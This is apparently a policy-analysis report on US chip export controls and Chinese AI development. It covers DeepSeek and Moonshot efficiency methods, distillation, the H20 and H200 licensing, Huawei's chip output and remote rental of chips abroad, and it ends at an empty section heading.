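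The origins of V3's methods support his view. Besides expert layers and 8-bit training, V3 uses multi-token prediction, in which the model learns to predict further ahead than the next token. For this, DeepSeek drew on a 2024 paper by Gloeckle and colleagues. V3 predicts the second token correctly 80–90% of the time, which lets it generate text 1.8 times as fast. Such borrowing is normal in AI research, and a lab could have combined the same ideas without export controls.

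**Distillation from American models.** Chinese labs may also have saved compute by training their models on the outputs of stronger American ones. On 8 September 2026 three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation (The Next Web, *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms...*, September 2026). Distillation is common and not in itself illegal, but OpenAI and Anthropic restrict using it to build competing models.

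Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique in talks with the United States that July, according to Reuters in *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals...* (November 2026). An unnamed US official said Washington considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap, but two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

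Distillation could explain part of what Chinese models can do, but not the engineering in this section. A model's answers do not reveal how its developer rounded numbers or scheduled traffic between chips, and DeepSeek has published much of the code for its own solutions. But distillation does make efficiency harder to measure, because a lab that learns from a stronger model's outputs benefits from the compute used to train that model, as DistilBERT did from BERT's, but does not count it. This makes gains that depend partly on better data, such as K3's, especially hard to interpret.

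### Whether the controls backfired or took effect late

Brookings argues that American companies had less reason to use each chip well because they could improve their models by buying more chips. DeepSeek, which could not do this, directed its engineers towards efficiency. Brookings expects that China will eventually make its own advanced chips and will then have both plentiful compute and efficient methods.

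The controls could have backfired even if some of the methods weren't new, by making Chinese labs better at combining and applying known ideas or by leading them to support Huawei's chips years earlier than they otherwise would have. V3's design for slow links and V4's tests on Ascend chips are evidence of such effects. But to show that the controls accelerated Chinese AI overall, Brookings would need to show that DeepSeek achieved more than it would have with plenty of H100s. Its commentary instead compares DeepSeek with American labs, which differ from it in many ways besides chip access.

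RAND argues that V3 was not a fair test of the controls because the first rules left the H800 on sale. The Commerce Department realised the mistake within a month but took a year to correct it. If it had acted sooner, DeepSeek would have had to use H20s. An H100 has 6.7 times the computing performance of an H20. With the same number of H20s, V3's eight-week training run would have taken about a year, although the H20's faster links might have recovered some of that time. RAND also expects the disadvantage to grow as American labs upgrade their chips and run more experiments.

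Later results are compatible with this prediction. DeepSeek estimated in 2026 that V4 was about three to six months behind the best models in reasoning, and Moonshot acknowledged that K3 trailed the strongest American systems. But RAND had recommended steadily tightening the controls, and the US government instead relaxed them later in 2025, so the Chinese labs' position in 2026 does not show what consistent controls would have done.

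The two readings are partly compatible, because a shortage can redirect research and also slow it down. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, is closer to RAND on the overall effect, and has named "the embargo on high-end chips" as the company's main constraint. Liang would benefit if the controls were lifted, but he also knows better than outside commentators what his engineers could have done with more chips.

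## What happens when labs with more compute adopt these methods

DeepSeek and Moonshot published most of the methods that made their models efficient, so American labs with many more chips can use them too. An efficiency gain found in China could therefore improve the best American models.

### The access effect and the performance effect

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) describes two effects of cheaper training. The access effect is that a given level of performance costs less, so more developers can reach it. The performance effect is that a given budget buys a better model, so the developers who spend the most can reach levels nobody has reached before. In 2017, it cost more than $1,000 to train a model that could classify a standard set of images with 93% accuracy. By 2021 it cost $5, so a student could afford to match the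 2017 model, and anyone still willing to spend $1,000 could train a better one.

Cheaper chips account for part of that fall in cost. A published method changes only the algorithmic part, but it has the same two effects. Suppose an American lab has seven times as much compute as a Chinese lab, which then discovers a method that makes training three times as efficient. The table shows each lab's effective compute, with the Chinese lab's original level set at 1.

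| Situation | Chinese lab | American lab | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the discovery | 1 | 7 | 7 |
| Only the Chinese lab uses the method | 3 | 7 | 2.3 |
| Both labs use it | 3 | 21 | 7 |
| Both use it, and the gain is twice as large at the American lab's scale | 3 | 42 | 14 |
| Both use it, and the gain is half as large at the American lab's scale | 3 | 10.5 | 3.5 |

When both labs get the same threefold gain, the Chinese lab rises from 1 to 3 and the American lab, at the frontier, rises from 7 to 21. The ratio between them stays at seven, and the Chinese lab is still below the American lab's old level. A second threefold gain for both would take the Chinese lab past that level, to 9, and the American lab to 63.

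If the gain grows with scale, as the transformer's did, publishing the method widens the gap between the labs. The gain can also shrink with scale, because a lab with few chips selects methods that work at the sizes it can train. Muon's advantage shrank in larger models until Moonshot's team fixed the problem. Only the American lab in the example can find out which case applies, because the Chinese lab can't run the test at seven times its own scale.

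The difference in performance between two labs can shrink even if the ratio of their compute stays constant. MIT IDE (2026), a research group on the digital economy, expects models trained with modest resources to approach the best ones, because each extra dollar of compute improves a model less than the one before. Suppose every tenfold increase in effective compute removes a fifth of a model's avoidable errors. If both labs' effective compute triples, each lab's avoidable errors fall by about a tenth, and so does the difference between them. Halving the difference would take a thousandfold increase, so the labs would converge slowly.

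Pilz and colleagues accept that leaders lose their advantage where performance has a ceiling. Software for reading handwritten digits, for example, passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s, and better methods have added little since. But they say a small lead can remain valuable because some abilities appear abruptly once a model is good enough, and because in trading or litigation the value comes from beating an opponent. The leaders have also raised their spending faster than anyone else, which widens the gap again.

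### The argument that controls speed up the unrestricted side

One can argue from these effects and induced innovation that chip controls speed up American AI. The controls push Chinese labs towards efficiency research, which those labs publish. American labs, which have been busy with larger training runs, then use this research without having to fund it, and apply it to compute that the Chinese labs don't have. The frontier moves further than it would have without the controls.

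Chinese efficiency research done in response to export controls speeds up American progress only if the controls increase the amount of useful research that reaches American labs. A larger share of Chinese research going to efficiency is not enough. Suppose Chinese labs would produce 100 useful results a year without controls, 20 of them new to American labs. With controls, they can run fewer experiments and produce only 60. If a third of those are new, American labs still learn 20 things. The controls speed up American progress if the share of new results is above a third and slow it down if the share is lower.

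Induced innovation suggests that the share of new results would rise, but neither the share nor the fall in output is known for real Chinese labs. The argument gets harder to sustain as the controls tighten, because labs can run fewer experiments. If output fell to 30 results, two thirds of them would have to be new.

American companies also work on efficiency, even without a shortage of chips. Nvidia has gone beyond DeepSeek's 8-bit training by using 4-bit numbers for most of the calculations in training its own language models. According to *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), Nvidia's report on the largest of these models, the loss stayed within about 0.4% of the loss from 16-bit training in comparison runs.

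The argument also assumes that Chinese labs publish because of the controls, or at least would publish as much with them as without. Jin and colleagues found that around major US policy events, Chinese developers increased their copying of AI code repositories by 0.143 copies per repository per week, compared with 0.012 for American developers. But copying a repository is different from publishing a method, and the study inferred each developer's country from the time of day. Both governments had promoted open-source AI before the controls began, so Chinese labs might have been just as open without the controls.

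### Who has adopted Chinese methods

The clearest case is Mistral Large 3, which the French company Mistral released in December 2025 with public parameters but no technical report. The machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka examined the model in *The Big LLM Architecture Comparison* and found that it has the same architecture as DeepSeek-V3, including the compressed attention memory, except that its experts are twice as large and half as many. The model uses Mistral's own system for dividing text into tokens, so Mistral probably trained it from scratch.

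Mistral built mixture-of-experts models before V3 but then moved away from them. Raschka credits V3 with reviving interest in the approach. In January 2026 the American company Arcee AI released Trinity Large, which follows DeepSeek in using many small experts, though Arcee made them somewhat larger than DeepSeek's to make the model run faster.

Nvidia has documented its borrowing in more detail:

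- **Predicting several tokens at once.** *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) credits this technique to both Gloeckle and colleagues and DeepSeek. Nvidia then improved it by using one set of parameters to predict tokens at different distances. In its tests, the model's drafts yielded 3.45 usable tokens per check on average, compared with 2.70 for DeepSeek-R1.
- **Reinforcement learning.** For *Nemotron 3 Ultra*, Nvidia used a version of GRPO, the algorithm with which DeepSeek trained R1 to reason, as *LLMs4All* (2025) describes. The model attempts each problem several times (16 in Nvidia's case) and learns from how each attempt compares with the others. This avoids training a second model to judge the attempts.
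- **Learning from several specialist models.** The Chinese company Xiaomi proposed a technique called multi-teacher on-policy distillation in its *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026). A student model writes its own answers, and specialist models score them. Nvidia reported using the technique about five months later, with more than ten specialists, and cited several works for it, including one of its own.

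Nvidia reports that Nemotron 3 Ultra is about as accurate as Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 and generates text 4.8 times as fast. Part of that speed advantage comes from Nvidia's own design, which replaces most attention layers with an alternative that needs less compute. Nvidia also ran the test on its own chips, with different software for each model. Still, an American company combined Chinese methods with its own and produced a faster model than the Chinese original.

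There is much less evidence about the largest American labs. In January 2025 Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, told investors that DeepSeek had "advances that we will hope to implement in our systems" (Griffin (2025), *Meta gains after Zuckerberg predicts ‘really big year’ in AI*). Around the same time, Fortune (2025) relayed a report that one team at Meta was considering how to restructure its Llama models to be more like DeepSeek's. These were plans, and both articles came too early to show what Meta later did. Google's open model Gemma 4, released in April 2026, keeps an older method of reducing the memory that attention uses instead of adopting DeepSeek's.

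The documented cases are mostly examples of the access effect, because the methods helped companies behind the frontier build better models. None includes a training run much larger than China's own. Judging by the parameters used per token and the number of training tokens, Nemotron 3 Ultra took about twice as much pretraining compute as V3, and DeepSeek's V4-Pro took about three times as much as V3. A jump at the frontier would require labs such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google to apply the methods to much larger runs, and those labs rarely describe how they train their models.

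### Using a Chinese model without adopting its methods

A company can run a Chinese model, or learn from its outputs, without using any of the methods behind it. For Nemotron 3 Ultra, Nvidia used Chinese models' outputs as well as the borrowed training methods. DeepSeek-V3.2 generated about 370,000 practice conversations in which a model carries out tasks on a computer. V3.2 and a variant of it also generated about 3.7 million answers to mathematical problems, and other Chinese models generated examples of searching the web and fixing software. Training a model on another model's outputs is called distillation, and US agencies accuse Chinese companies of distilling American models.

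Training data generated by a Chinese model saves an American developer compute, but it mainly passes on what the Chinese model can already do. An efficient training method is more likely to lead to models more capable than any existing one, because an American lab can use it in a training run that needs more compute than any Chinese lab has.

The popularity of Chinese models is weak evidence that their training methods have spread, because a researcher can run an experiment on Alibaba's Qwen without adopting anything from the way Alibaba trained it. *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (2026) examined research papers on language models. Among papers from 2026 that used a single family of models, Chinese models accounted for 60.5% of the use of open-weight models (those whose parameters anyone can download). Qwen appeared in 22% of these papers and OpenAI's open model in 0.7%.

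Patents are no better a measure. Jin and colleagues found that US patents often mention Llama, ChatGPT and Claude but almost never Qwen or DeepSeek, even though researchers at American companies mention the Chinese models in their papers. They suspect that some commercial use goes unreported because of legal caution. A search for model names would also miss a company that copied a method but gave its own model a different name.

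### Whether leading labs already had equivalents

The strongest American labs may have gained little from DeepSeek's papers because they had already made similar discoveries privately. OpenAI published the design and training methods of GPT-2 in 2019 but almost nothing about GPT-4 in 2023. Pilz and colleagues write that advances at such labs now spread mainly when employees change jobs, somebody leaks them, or another lab finds the same thing independently.

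If the American lab in the worked example already had an equivalent method, its effective compute was 21 from the start. The Chinese discovery then raises the Chinese lab from 1 to 3 but does not advance the frontier, so the true ratio between the labs falls from 21 to 7.

Amodei, who runs a leading lab, writes in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* that every frontier company regularly finds efficiency improvements, which he calls compute multipliers. Many are about 1.2x, some about 2x, and a very few about 10x. To the extent that American labs had not already found DeepSeek's innovations, he expected American and Chinese labs to apply them soon to training runs costing billions of dollars. He also expected companies to spend the savings on better models instead of buying fewer chips, which is the performance effect.

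Amodei nevertheless thought American labs would match V3's low cost without copying DeepSeek, and he denied that the controls were the main reason for DeepSeek's innovations. He runs a competitor and supports the controls, so he has an interest in both claims. But he also called DeepSeek's work on attention memory and expert layers particularly innovative, which suggests at least some of it was new to him.

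A lab can also match DeepSeek's overall efficiency without using the same methods. Four separate gains of 1.2 roughly double efficiency (1.2 × 1.2 × 1.2 × 1.2 ≈ 2.1), and one larger discovery might do the same. DeepSeek's methods would then help only if they save compute that the lab's own methods still waste. Compressing attention memory would help little at a lab that already has another good way to shrink that memory, but it could still help a lab whose gains came from better training data.

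Dated experiment records and code would be the best evidence of whether a lab had tested an equivalent before DeepSeek published, and the lab could show them to an auditor without making them public. Former employees could give similar but less reliable information. Patent applications filed before V3's release in December 2024 should mostly have become public by mid-2026. A matching application would support the objection, but finding none would be only weak evidence against it, because labs often keep methods secret rather than patent them.

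Prices are weaker evidence of adoption. If a lab adopted a way to save attention memory soon after DeepSeek published it, the lab's price for processing long texts might fall within months, but new chips or tougher competition could also lower it. Gemma 4 is ambiguous evidence too. Google may have kept its older design because it works just as well, or it may use something quite different in its closed models.

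On present evidence, Chinese methods have clearly helped other developers of open models. They have plausibly advanced the American frontier too, but this is unproven. Export controls caused any such advance only if they led Chinese labs to methods the labs would not otherwise have found.

### If Chinese labs stop publishing

American labs can benefit from Chinese research only while they can see it. The Chinese government still favours openness, and President Xi Jinping called for open-source development and sharing at the 2026 World Artificial Intelligence Conference. Jin and colleagues report that Moonshot and Z.ai have become more open over time. But a lab could follow the government's policy by releasing its models while keeping its best training methods secret.

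Publishing a model's parameters reveals its architecture, which is how Raschka could identify Mistral's. If a lab published parameters but kept its training methods private, competitors could still copy expert layers and compressed attention memory. They could not easily work out which optimizer the lab used, how it controlled rounding errors or how it scheduled traffic between chips. Future methods like Moonshot's version of Muon could therefore stay private.

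If the Chinese lab in the worked example kept its threefold gain to itself, the ratio would stay at 2.3 until the American lab found an equivalent. There would be an algorithmic overhang, because nobody would have applied the method at the largest available scale. The controls would no longer speed up American labs through published research. The US government would also find it harder to judge how far behind Chinese labs were, because it could not tell from the number of chips they had how well they used them.

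Secrecy would hurt China as well. Moonshot based Kimi K2 on DeepSeek-V3's architecture, and Z.ai's GLM-5 uses both DeepSeek's compressed attention memory and its sparse attention. Earlier, many Chinese labs had built on Meta's Llama, according to Stanford HAI. If DeepSeek stopped publishing, other Chinese labs would have to repeat its experiments, using chips that are already scarce.

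## What happens when a restricted country regains advanced chips

Some critics of the chip controls predict that a country that has learned to use limited compute efficiently will leap ahead once it gets more. Brookings made a version of this prediction in January 2025. The US government has since eased its controls twice, and Chinese companies are making more of their own chips, so there is now some evidence to test it against.

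A lab that gets more compute will almost always build better models, but critics of export controls predict an overshoot, in which the lab passes the level it would have reached without the controls.

Suppose a control cuts a lab's compute to a fifth of what it would otherwise have had, and the government later lifts the control completely. The table shows the lab's effective compute for three possible effects of the control on its algorithmic efficiency. A value of 1 is the lab's effective compute without controls.

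| Lab's efficiency compared with no controls | Effective compute under the controls | Effective compute after full access returns |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times as high, because scarcity spurred research | 0.3 | 1.5 |
| The same | 0.2 | 1 |
| 45% as high, because the lab could run fewer experiments | 0.09 | 0.45 |

Effective compute rises fivefold in every case, so Chinese models would get much better after the controls ended even if the controls had slowed Chinese research. That improvement alone would therefore not prove the prediction right. Only the lab with the 1.5-fold gain passes the level it would have reached without controls.

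### How large and how fast a leap could be

The effect of regaining advanced chips depends heavily on how many the country gets. An H200 calculates about as fast as the H800s on which DeepSeek trained V3, so 10,000 H200s could repeat V3's eight-week run in about twelve days. At 40% of their top speed, the same 10,000 chips would need more than nine months for a run of 10^26 FLOP, the threshold in California's law, while 100,000 would need one month. The number of chips needed for training also keeps growing. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* puts the training of GPT-4 at about 25,000 chips and cites estimates that a run could take millions by 2030.

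Labs would use some of the new chips to serve customers rather than to train models. The Chinese government wants AI to reach 70% of the economy by 2027, and Goujon, Reynolds and colleagues write in *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* (2026) that China's data centres already struggle to meet demand. A company that used half its new chips to serve customers would get only half the increase in training compute.

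Some of the methods developed under scarcity also lose value on better chips. Suppose a lab has made its training three times as productive, with a factor of 1.5 coming from working around slow links between chips and a factor of 2 from needing fewer FLOP. If the lab moves to chips with fast links, its advantage over a lab that always had such chips is a factor of 2, not 3. DeepSeek's expert layers and Moonshot's version of Muon would still save compute on an H200, but DeepSeek's ways of avoiding traffic between chips would help less.

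New chips need data centres and power supplies, which can take years to build. Mainland China is ahead of the United States and its allies in energy, according to Goujon and colleagues. They also assume that the best American chips deliver 2.5 times the performance of Chinese chips for the same power, so a data centre that switched to the American chips could do up to 2.5 times as much computing without a larger power supply. The gain from an older chip such as the H200 would be smaller. Engineers would still have to adapt any software written for Huawei's chips.

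### The return of the H20

The Trump administration stopped sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China in April 2025. Three months later it assured the company that sales could resume, Becher reports in *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*.

Few chips followed. In August, Nvidia reported that it had shipped no H20s to Chinese customers in the previous quarter, according to Fortune. The administration had announced that it would take 15% of the proceeds from such sales but had not yet published a rule. Fortune also reported Nvidia's estimate that it could ship $2 billion to $5 billion worth of H20s in the next quarter if geopolitical problems did not prevent it.

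The US government granted licences, as TrendForce noted, but the large orders never came. Blockchain News put H20 sales for that quarter at about $50 million, or 2.5% of the low end of Nvidia's range. Nvidia's total revenue that quarter was $57 billion.

We can therefore learn almost nothing from the H20's return about what Chinese labs would do with more chips. DeepSeek released its sparse-attention model V3.2 within months of the reversal, but so few H20s had arrived by then that they can hardly explain the release.

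### The H200 licences

The administration went further on 8 December 2025, when it announced that it would allow sales of the H200, which has more than six times the H20's processing power. By the end of May 2026, the Commerce Department had approved shipments of 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese companies, according to AsiaOne's *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026). These included 150,000 for Tencent, 75,000 for Alibaba, 43,000 for Baidu and 4,000 for the carmaker BYD. The approvals became public only on 19 November, when the chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee released licensing records, according to the committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026).

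Far fewer chips were delivered than approved. On 14 July 2026 Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce official in charge of export controls, told Congress that there had been "minimal exports" of H200s to China, according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). In August the Financial Times reported that ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, and Tencent had each received about 10,000. Together, that is about 2% of the approved chips.

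Nvidia's accounts also suggest that deliveries were small. The Next Web's *Nvidia ships first H200 chips to China, but expects no data-centre revenue* (2026) reports that H200s for China made up less than 1% of Nvidia's $89 billion in quarterly data-centre revenue. Nvidia assumed no data-centre computing revenue from China in its forecast for the next quarter.

By then the main obstacle was the Chinese government, which approves imports case by case (James, 2026, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*). The United States had cleared ByteDance and Tencent to buy up to 100,000 H200s each, but to support Chinese chipmakers, Beijing wanted them to keep most of the chips outside the mainland. Regulators told companies they could ship the chips to Hong Kong, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026), which relays the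 Financial Times report. Hong Kong does not have the electricity to run them, according to Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries*.

No Chinese model has yet shown an abrupt improvement that the H200s could explain. The most obvious candidate, Moonshot's Kimi K3, came out in July 2026, the same month Kessler described exports as minimal. Its efficiency gain over the previous year was also close to the long-term trend. After its release, US officials began to examine the Nvidia chips that Chinese firms rent abroad (Stanciuc, 2026, *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips*).

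It is also too early to expect much from the H200s. A lab that received 10,000 of them in the summer would need months to install them, run experiments and train a large model. The export restriction had never been complete, even before it was relaxed. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) estimates that more than 1.5 gigawatts' worth of restricted Nvidia chips reached China. A better test would be to compare later models from companies that received H200s with models from companies that did not.

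Large deliveries could have had a much greater effect. Just after the December 2025 decision, McGuire's *China's AI Chip Deficit*, written for the Council on Foreign Relations, estimated the effect of exporting three million H200s in 2026. China would have acquired more computing power that year than it could produce itself in any year before 2028 or 2029. If four companies had shared the chips equally, each could have built a data centre about three times as powerful as the largest then operating. The deliveries reported by August 2026 were less than 1% of the three million.

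### How quickly the compute gap could narrow

Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, a research note of 2 December 2026, projects the compute gap under two US policies. It measures the gap as the computing power installed in the United States divided by all the computing power available to Chinese firms.

Under the first policy, the US government lets Chinese firms use American AI compute remotely, but only through large US cloud companies. Under the second, it strictly enforces controls on remote access and smuggling and withdraws the H200 licences. Strict enforcement would widen the 2027 gap from 6 to 12. The outcome in 2030 depends heavily on how many chips China can make itself.

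| US policy | Gap in 2027 | Gap in 2030, weak growth in Chinese chip output | Gap in 2030, strong growth in Chinese chip output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulated access through US cloud companies | 7 | 5 | 3 |
| Strict enforcement | 12 | 17 | 5 |

Chinese firms would have about 42% less compute in 2027 under strict enforcement than under regulated access, assuming the United States had the same amount under both policies. By 2030, the policy would matter most if Chinese chipmakers did badly. The gap between US and Chinese compute would then be more than three times as large under strict enforcement as under regulated access, compared with less than twice as large if they did well.

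Even the steepest narrowing of the gap takes three years. Suppose American compute grows by a factor of 2.25 a year, the worldwide rate in AI 2027's forecast. It would then be about 11 times as large in 2030 as in 2027. For the gap to fall from 7-fold to 3-fold in that time, the compute available to Chinese firms would have to grow about 27-fold, which would take American firms four years. Chinese firms would therefore gain about one year on American firms over three years.

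For the gap to fall from 12 to 5 under strict enforcement, Chinese compute would also have to grow 27-fold, tripling every year for three years, and most of that growth would have to come from Chinese chips. If Chinese compute only doubled every year, the gap would widen to 17.

Large sales of chips could narrow the gap faster. The think tank IFP estimated that the United States would obtain 31 times as much AI computing power as China in 2026 if the US government banned all chip exports and nobody smuggled any. If the government allowed sales of the B30A, a version of a newer Nvidia chip proposed for China, the ratio would be less than 4.

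Suppose the United States starts with 7 units of compute and China with 1. If American compute grows 2.25-fold in a year, the United States adds 8.75 units. If China adds a quarter as much, the American lead falls from 7 times China's compute to just under 5 times. With regulated access and weak growth in Chinese chip output, the lead would take three years to fall that far. But President Trump declined to approve the B30A, and Beijing's treatment of the H200 suggests that Chinese companies might not have been free to buy the B30A in such numbers.

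Rhodium Group thinks the United States is more likely to follow a muddled path between the two policies, because the administration fears Chinese retaliation and the influence of technology executives in the White House rises and falls. China would meanwhile continue its drive for self-reliance. Rhodium Group also thinks any coherent policy, including the more permissive one, requires ending smuggling and unregulated remote access.

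Narrowing the compute gap may not narrow the gap between models by a similar amount. American firms spent five times as much as Chinese firms on data centres in 2022 and 2023, and ten times as much in 2025. Goujon and colleagues nevertheless find that Chinese models moved closer to American ones, which they attribute to better algorithms, distillation, evasion of the controls and gaps in the rules. If Chinese labs already compensate for missing chips in these ways, more chips might improve their models less than the added compute would suggest, or might multiply the benefit of the better algorithms. Deliveries so far have been too small to show which is the case.

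### Huawei's chips as a second route

China could also regain compute without any change in US policy by making more AI chips. Huawei is China's leading designer of these chips, and estimates of how many of its Ascend chips can be made vary widely.

| Estimate | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Commerce Department (all Chinese AI chips) | 200,000 | – | – |
| People familiar with Huawei's plans | 300,000–400,000 | – | – |
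| SemiAnalysis, a research firm | 200,000–300,000 | – | – |
| McGuire, median case | 400,000 | 1 million | 2 million |
| McGuire, high case | 800,000 | 2 million | 4 million |
| Goujon and colleagues | – | – | 1.2 million to more than 6 million |

The last row covers only the supply of logic dies, the pieces of silicon that do the calculations. The low figure assumes that few dies work and that Huawei's Ascend chips take up a quarter of China's most advanced production capacity. The high figure assumes that half the dies work and that Ascend chips take up half the capacity.

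A finished chip also needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of fast memory that supply the processor with data. The United States restricted HBM sales to China in December 2024. SemiAnalysis estimated that Huawei could produce up to 1.5 million dies in 2025 but finish only 200,000 to 300,000 chips, because it lacked enough HBM.

Two South Korean companies, SK Hynix and Samsung, and the American company Micron control the world market for HBM. China's CXMT planned to mass-produce one type in 2026, but in late November no Chinese company was yet making HBM in volume, according to *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* (Downing, 2026). Huawei was shipping its own HBM but did not name the manufacturer. Unless Chinese production grows quickly, there will not be enough HBM to turn all six million dies into finished chips in 2027.

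Even the 2025 figures may overstate what China could make by itself. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that manufactures Nvidia's chips, illicitly produced nearly three million Ascend dies for Huawei in 2023 and 2024, and McGuire notes that some chips finished in 2025 may contain them.

McGuire mainly compares Huawei with Nvidia. In his high case, Huawei would produce about 5% of Nvidia's total computing power in 2025 and only 2% in 2027, because Nvidia's chips are improving much faster. The best American chips were about five times as powerful as Huawei's best in late 2025, and company plans implied they would be 17 times as powerful by the second half of 2027. With the same computing power per chip as in the high case, even six million of Huawei's Ascend chips would provide only about 3% of Nvidia's total in 2027.

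This is good evidence that Huawei will not soon rival Nvidia. It is weaker evidence on whether Chinese labs could advance quickly, which depends on how much compute they gain relative to what they have now. In McGuire's median case, the number of Huawei chips grows fivefold in two years. Computing power would grow somewhat less, because the Ascend 950 series that Huawei planned for 2026 performs fewer operations than its best existing chip, the 910C. The comparison also leaves out other Chinese designers, such as Cambricon.

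Chinese labs may also get less from a Huawei chip than its specifications suggest. The 910C has specifications close to those of Nvidia's H100, but DeepSeek's researchers found it performed about 60% as well. Huawei wants its chips to be able to run every AI model, according to The Irish Times' *Huawei set to unveil China's answer to Nvidia AI chips* (2026). If it succeeds, labs will spend less time adapting their software.

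Huawei has also moved faster than McGuire expected. In September 2025, it scheduled the Ascend 960, its first chip more powerful than the H200, for the last quarter of 2027. A year later, Huawei split the 960 into two chips and moved the scheduled release of the training chip forward three quarters, to early 2027, according to *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* (Peddie, 2026). But Huawei admitted that it cannot make enough chips to meet demand.

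### Whether controls hasten self-reliance

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, argues that tighter controls would make China self-reliant sooner and waste a chance to keep it dependent on American compute. Digital Citizen's *NVIDIA expects no China data center revenue even after H200 export approval* reports an interview in which Huang said that Chinese chip companies were doing well because Nvidia had effectively left much of the market to them. Huang has a commercial interest in this argument, but sales in China are consistent with it.

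Huawei and Cambricon were set to dominate the Chinese market for AI servers by June 2026, according to *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China's AI chip market* (Deng, 2026). Analysts forecast that Chinese chips will almost completely replace foreign ones, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market*. Goujon and colleagues found that sales by the five largest Chinese makers of chipmaking equipment grew by an average of 36% a year over the seven quarters after mid-2024, while sales in China by the five leading foreign suppliers fell by 3% a year.

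Domestic chipmakers can gain market share even as the country's companies get less compute. Suppose Chinese companies buy a million foreign chips and 500,000 domestic ones in a year. After a ban, they buy 100,000 foreign chips and 900,000 domestic ones a year. The domestic share has risen from 33% to 90%, but companies are buying a third fewer chips.

The effect on self-reliance also depends on what the United States restricts. A ban on Nvidia's chips sends customers to Huawei, and their money can pay for research. Restrictions on HBM and manufacturing equipment limit the number and quality of chips Huawei can make. McGuire attributes Huawei's slow progress mainly to the equipment controls. Foreign suppliers still account for about three quarters of equipment sales in China, and the country's most advanced factories depend on them for maintenance. Huang's argument is therefore much stronger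 against controls on finished chips than against controls on equipment.

McGuire, who supports the controls, believed in December 2025 that Beijing was refusing H20s to get access to better chips. That explanation became less convincing when the United States approved the H200 and Beijing still tried to keep most of the chips out of the mainland. Beijing could be holding out for even better chips, but it says it wants to support domestic chipmakers, which suggests that allowing exports will not quickly make China dependent on Nvidia again.

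China began working toward self-reliance well before the first AI chip controls. It relied completely on foreign memory chips in 2015 and has since developed globally competitive producers. The controls may have made the policy more urgent without being its original cause. Selling chips also has risks. The Cipher Brief, a national-security publication, reports that critics worry American companies could end up financing the Chinese AI that replaces their own.

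Rhodium Group's projections allow a rough check on Huang's argument. The assumption most favourable to Huang is that strict enforcement guarantees strong growth in Chinese chip output and regulated access guarantees weak growth. On that assumption, the compute gap in 2030 would be 5 under either policy, and the United States would have had a larger lead in 2027 under strict enforcement. If strict enforcement raised Chinese output by less than this, the gap in 2030 would probably be larger under strict enforcement.

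Huang's case is stronger for the years after 2030. If China had a large chip industry, it could keep expanding its compute whatever the United States did. If it relied on American cloud companies instead, a change in US policy could cut off much of its compute.

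## Training abroad and renting chips remotely

Chinese companies rented chips in Malaysia, Singapore and elsewhere while the United States controlled exports of the same chips to China. Economists call it leakage when a restricted activity moves to a place or supplier that the restriction does not cover.

The term is best known from climate policy. If one country taxes the carbon emissions of its steelworks, some production moves to countries without the tax, and emissions there rise. When a government raises its tax on profits, however, a company can record more of its profits in a low-tax country without moving its staff or factories. Renting chips is closer to shifting profits, because a Beijing lab's engineers can stay in Beijing while their calculations run in Malaysia.

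The leakage rate compares two changes, both of which must result from the restriction:

leakage rate = increase in the activity outside the restriction's reach ÷ reduction in the activity within its reach

If a carbon tax cuts emissions at home by 100 tonnes and raises them abroad by 20 tonnes, the leakage rate is 20% and world emissions fall by 80 tonnes. Similarly, if an export control keeps 100,000 chips out of China and Chinese firms respond by renting 30,000 such chips elsewhere, the leakage rate is 30% and the firms have 70,000 fewer chips than they would have had without the control. Chips that a Chinese company would have rented abroad anyway, for instance to serve foreign users, do not count as leakage.

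### Why the chip controls did not cover renting

An export control applies when goods, software or technology cross a border. If a supplier ships a chip to a data centre in Malaysia, that is an export to Malaysia. A Chinese firm that rents the chip sends it data and receives results over a network, while the chip stays in Malaysia.

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which writes the export rules, adopted this view in a January 2009 opinion and reaffirmed it in another in 2014, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, an alert by the law firm Wiley. Both opinions long predate the AI chip controls.

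Since November 2023, exporters have needed a licence to send advanced chips to any company headquartered in China, wherever the company wants to use them. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) confirmed that this requirement still applied. A Chinese firm's Malaysian subsidiary therefore could not buy the chips without a licence, but it could rent them from a Malaysian company that had bought them lawfully.

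The US government could have acted sooner, since BIS had the authority to put remote-access conditions in its chip licences but had not historically used it (Carnegie Endowment, 2026). Carnegie suspects that the gap served a purpose, because renting lets Washington see what Chinese technology companies are doing, preserves American suppliers' market share and leaves the government something to restrict later. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, also describes the Malaysian trade as largely a system that the US government chose.

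The US House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to cloud computing, by 369 votes to 22 in January 2026, according to Introl's *Remote Access Security Act*. The bill was still pending in early December.

### How much compute Chinese firms rent

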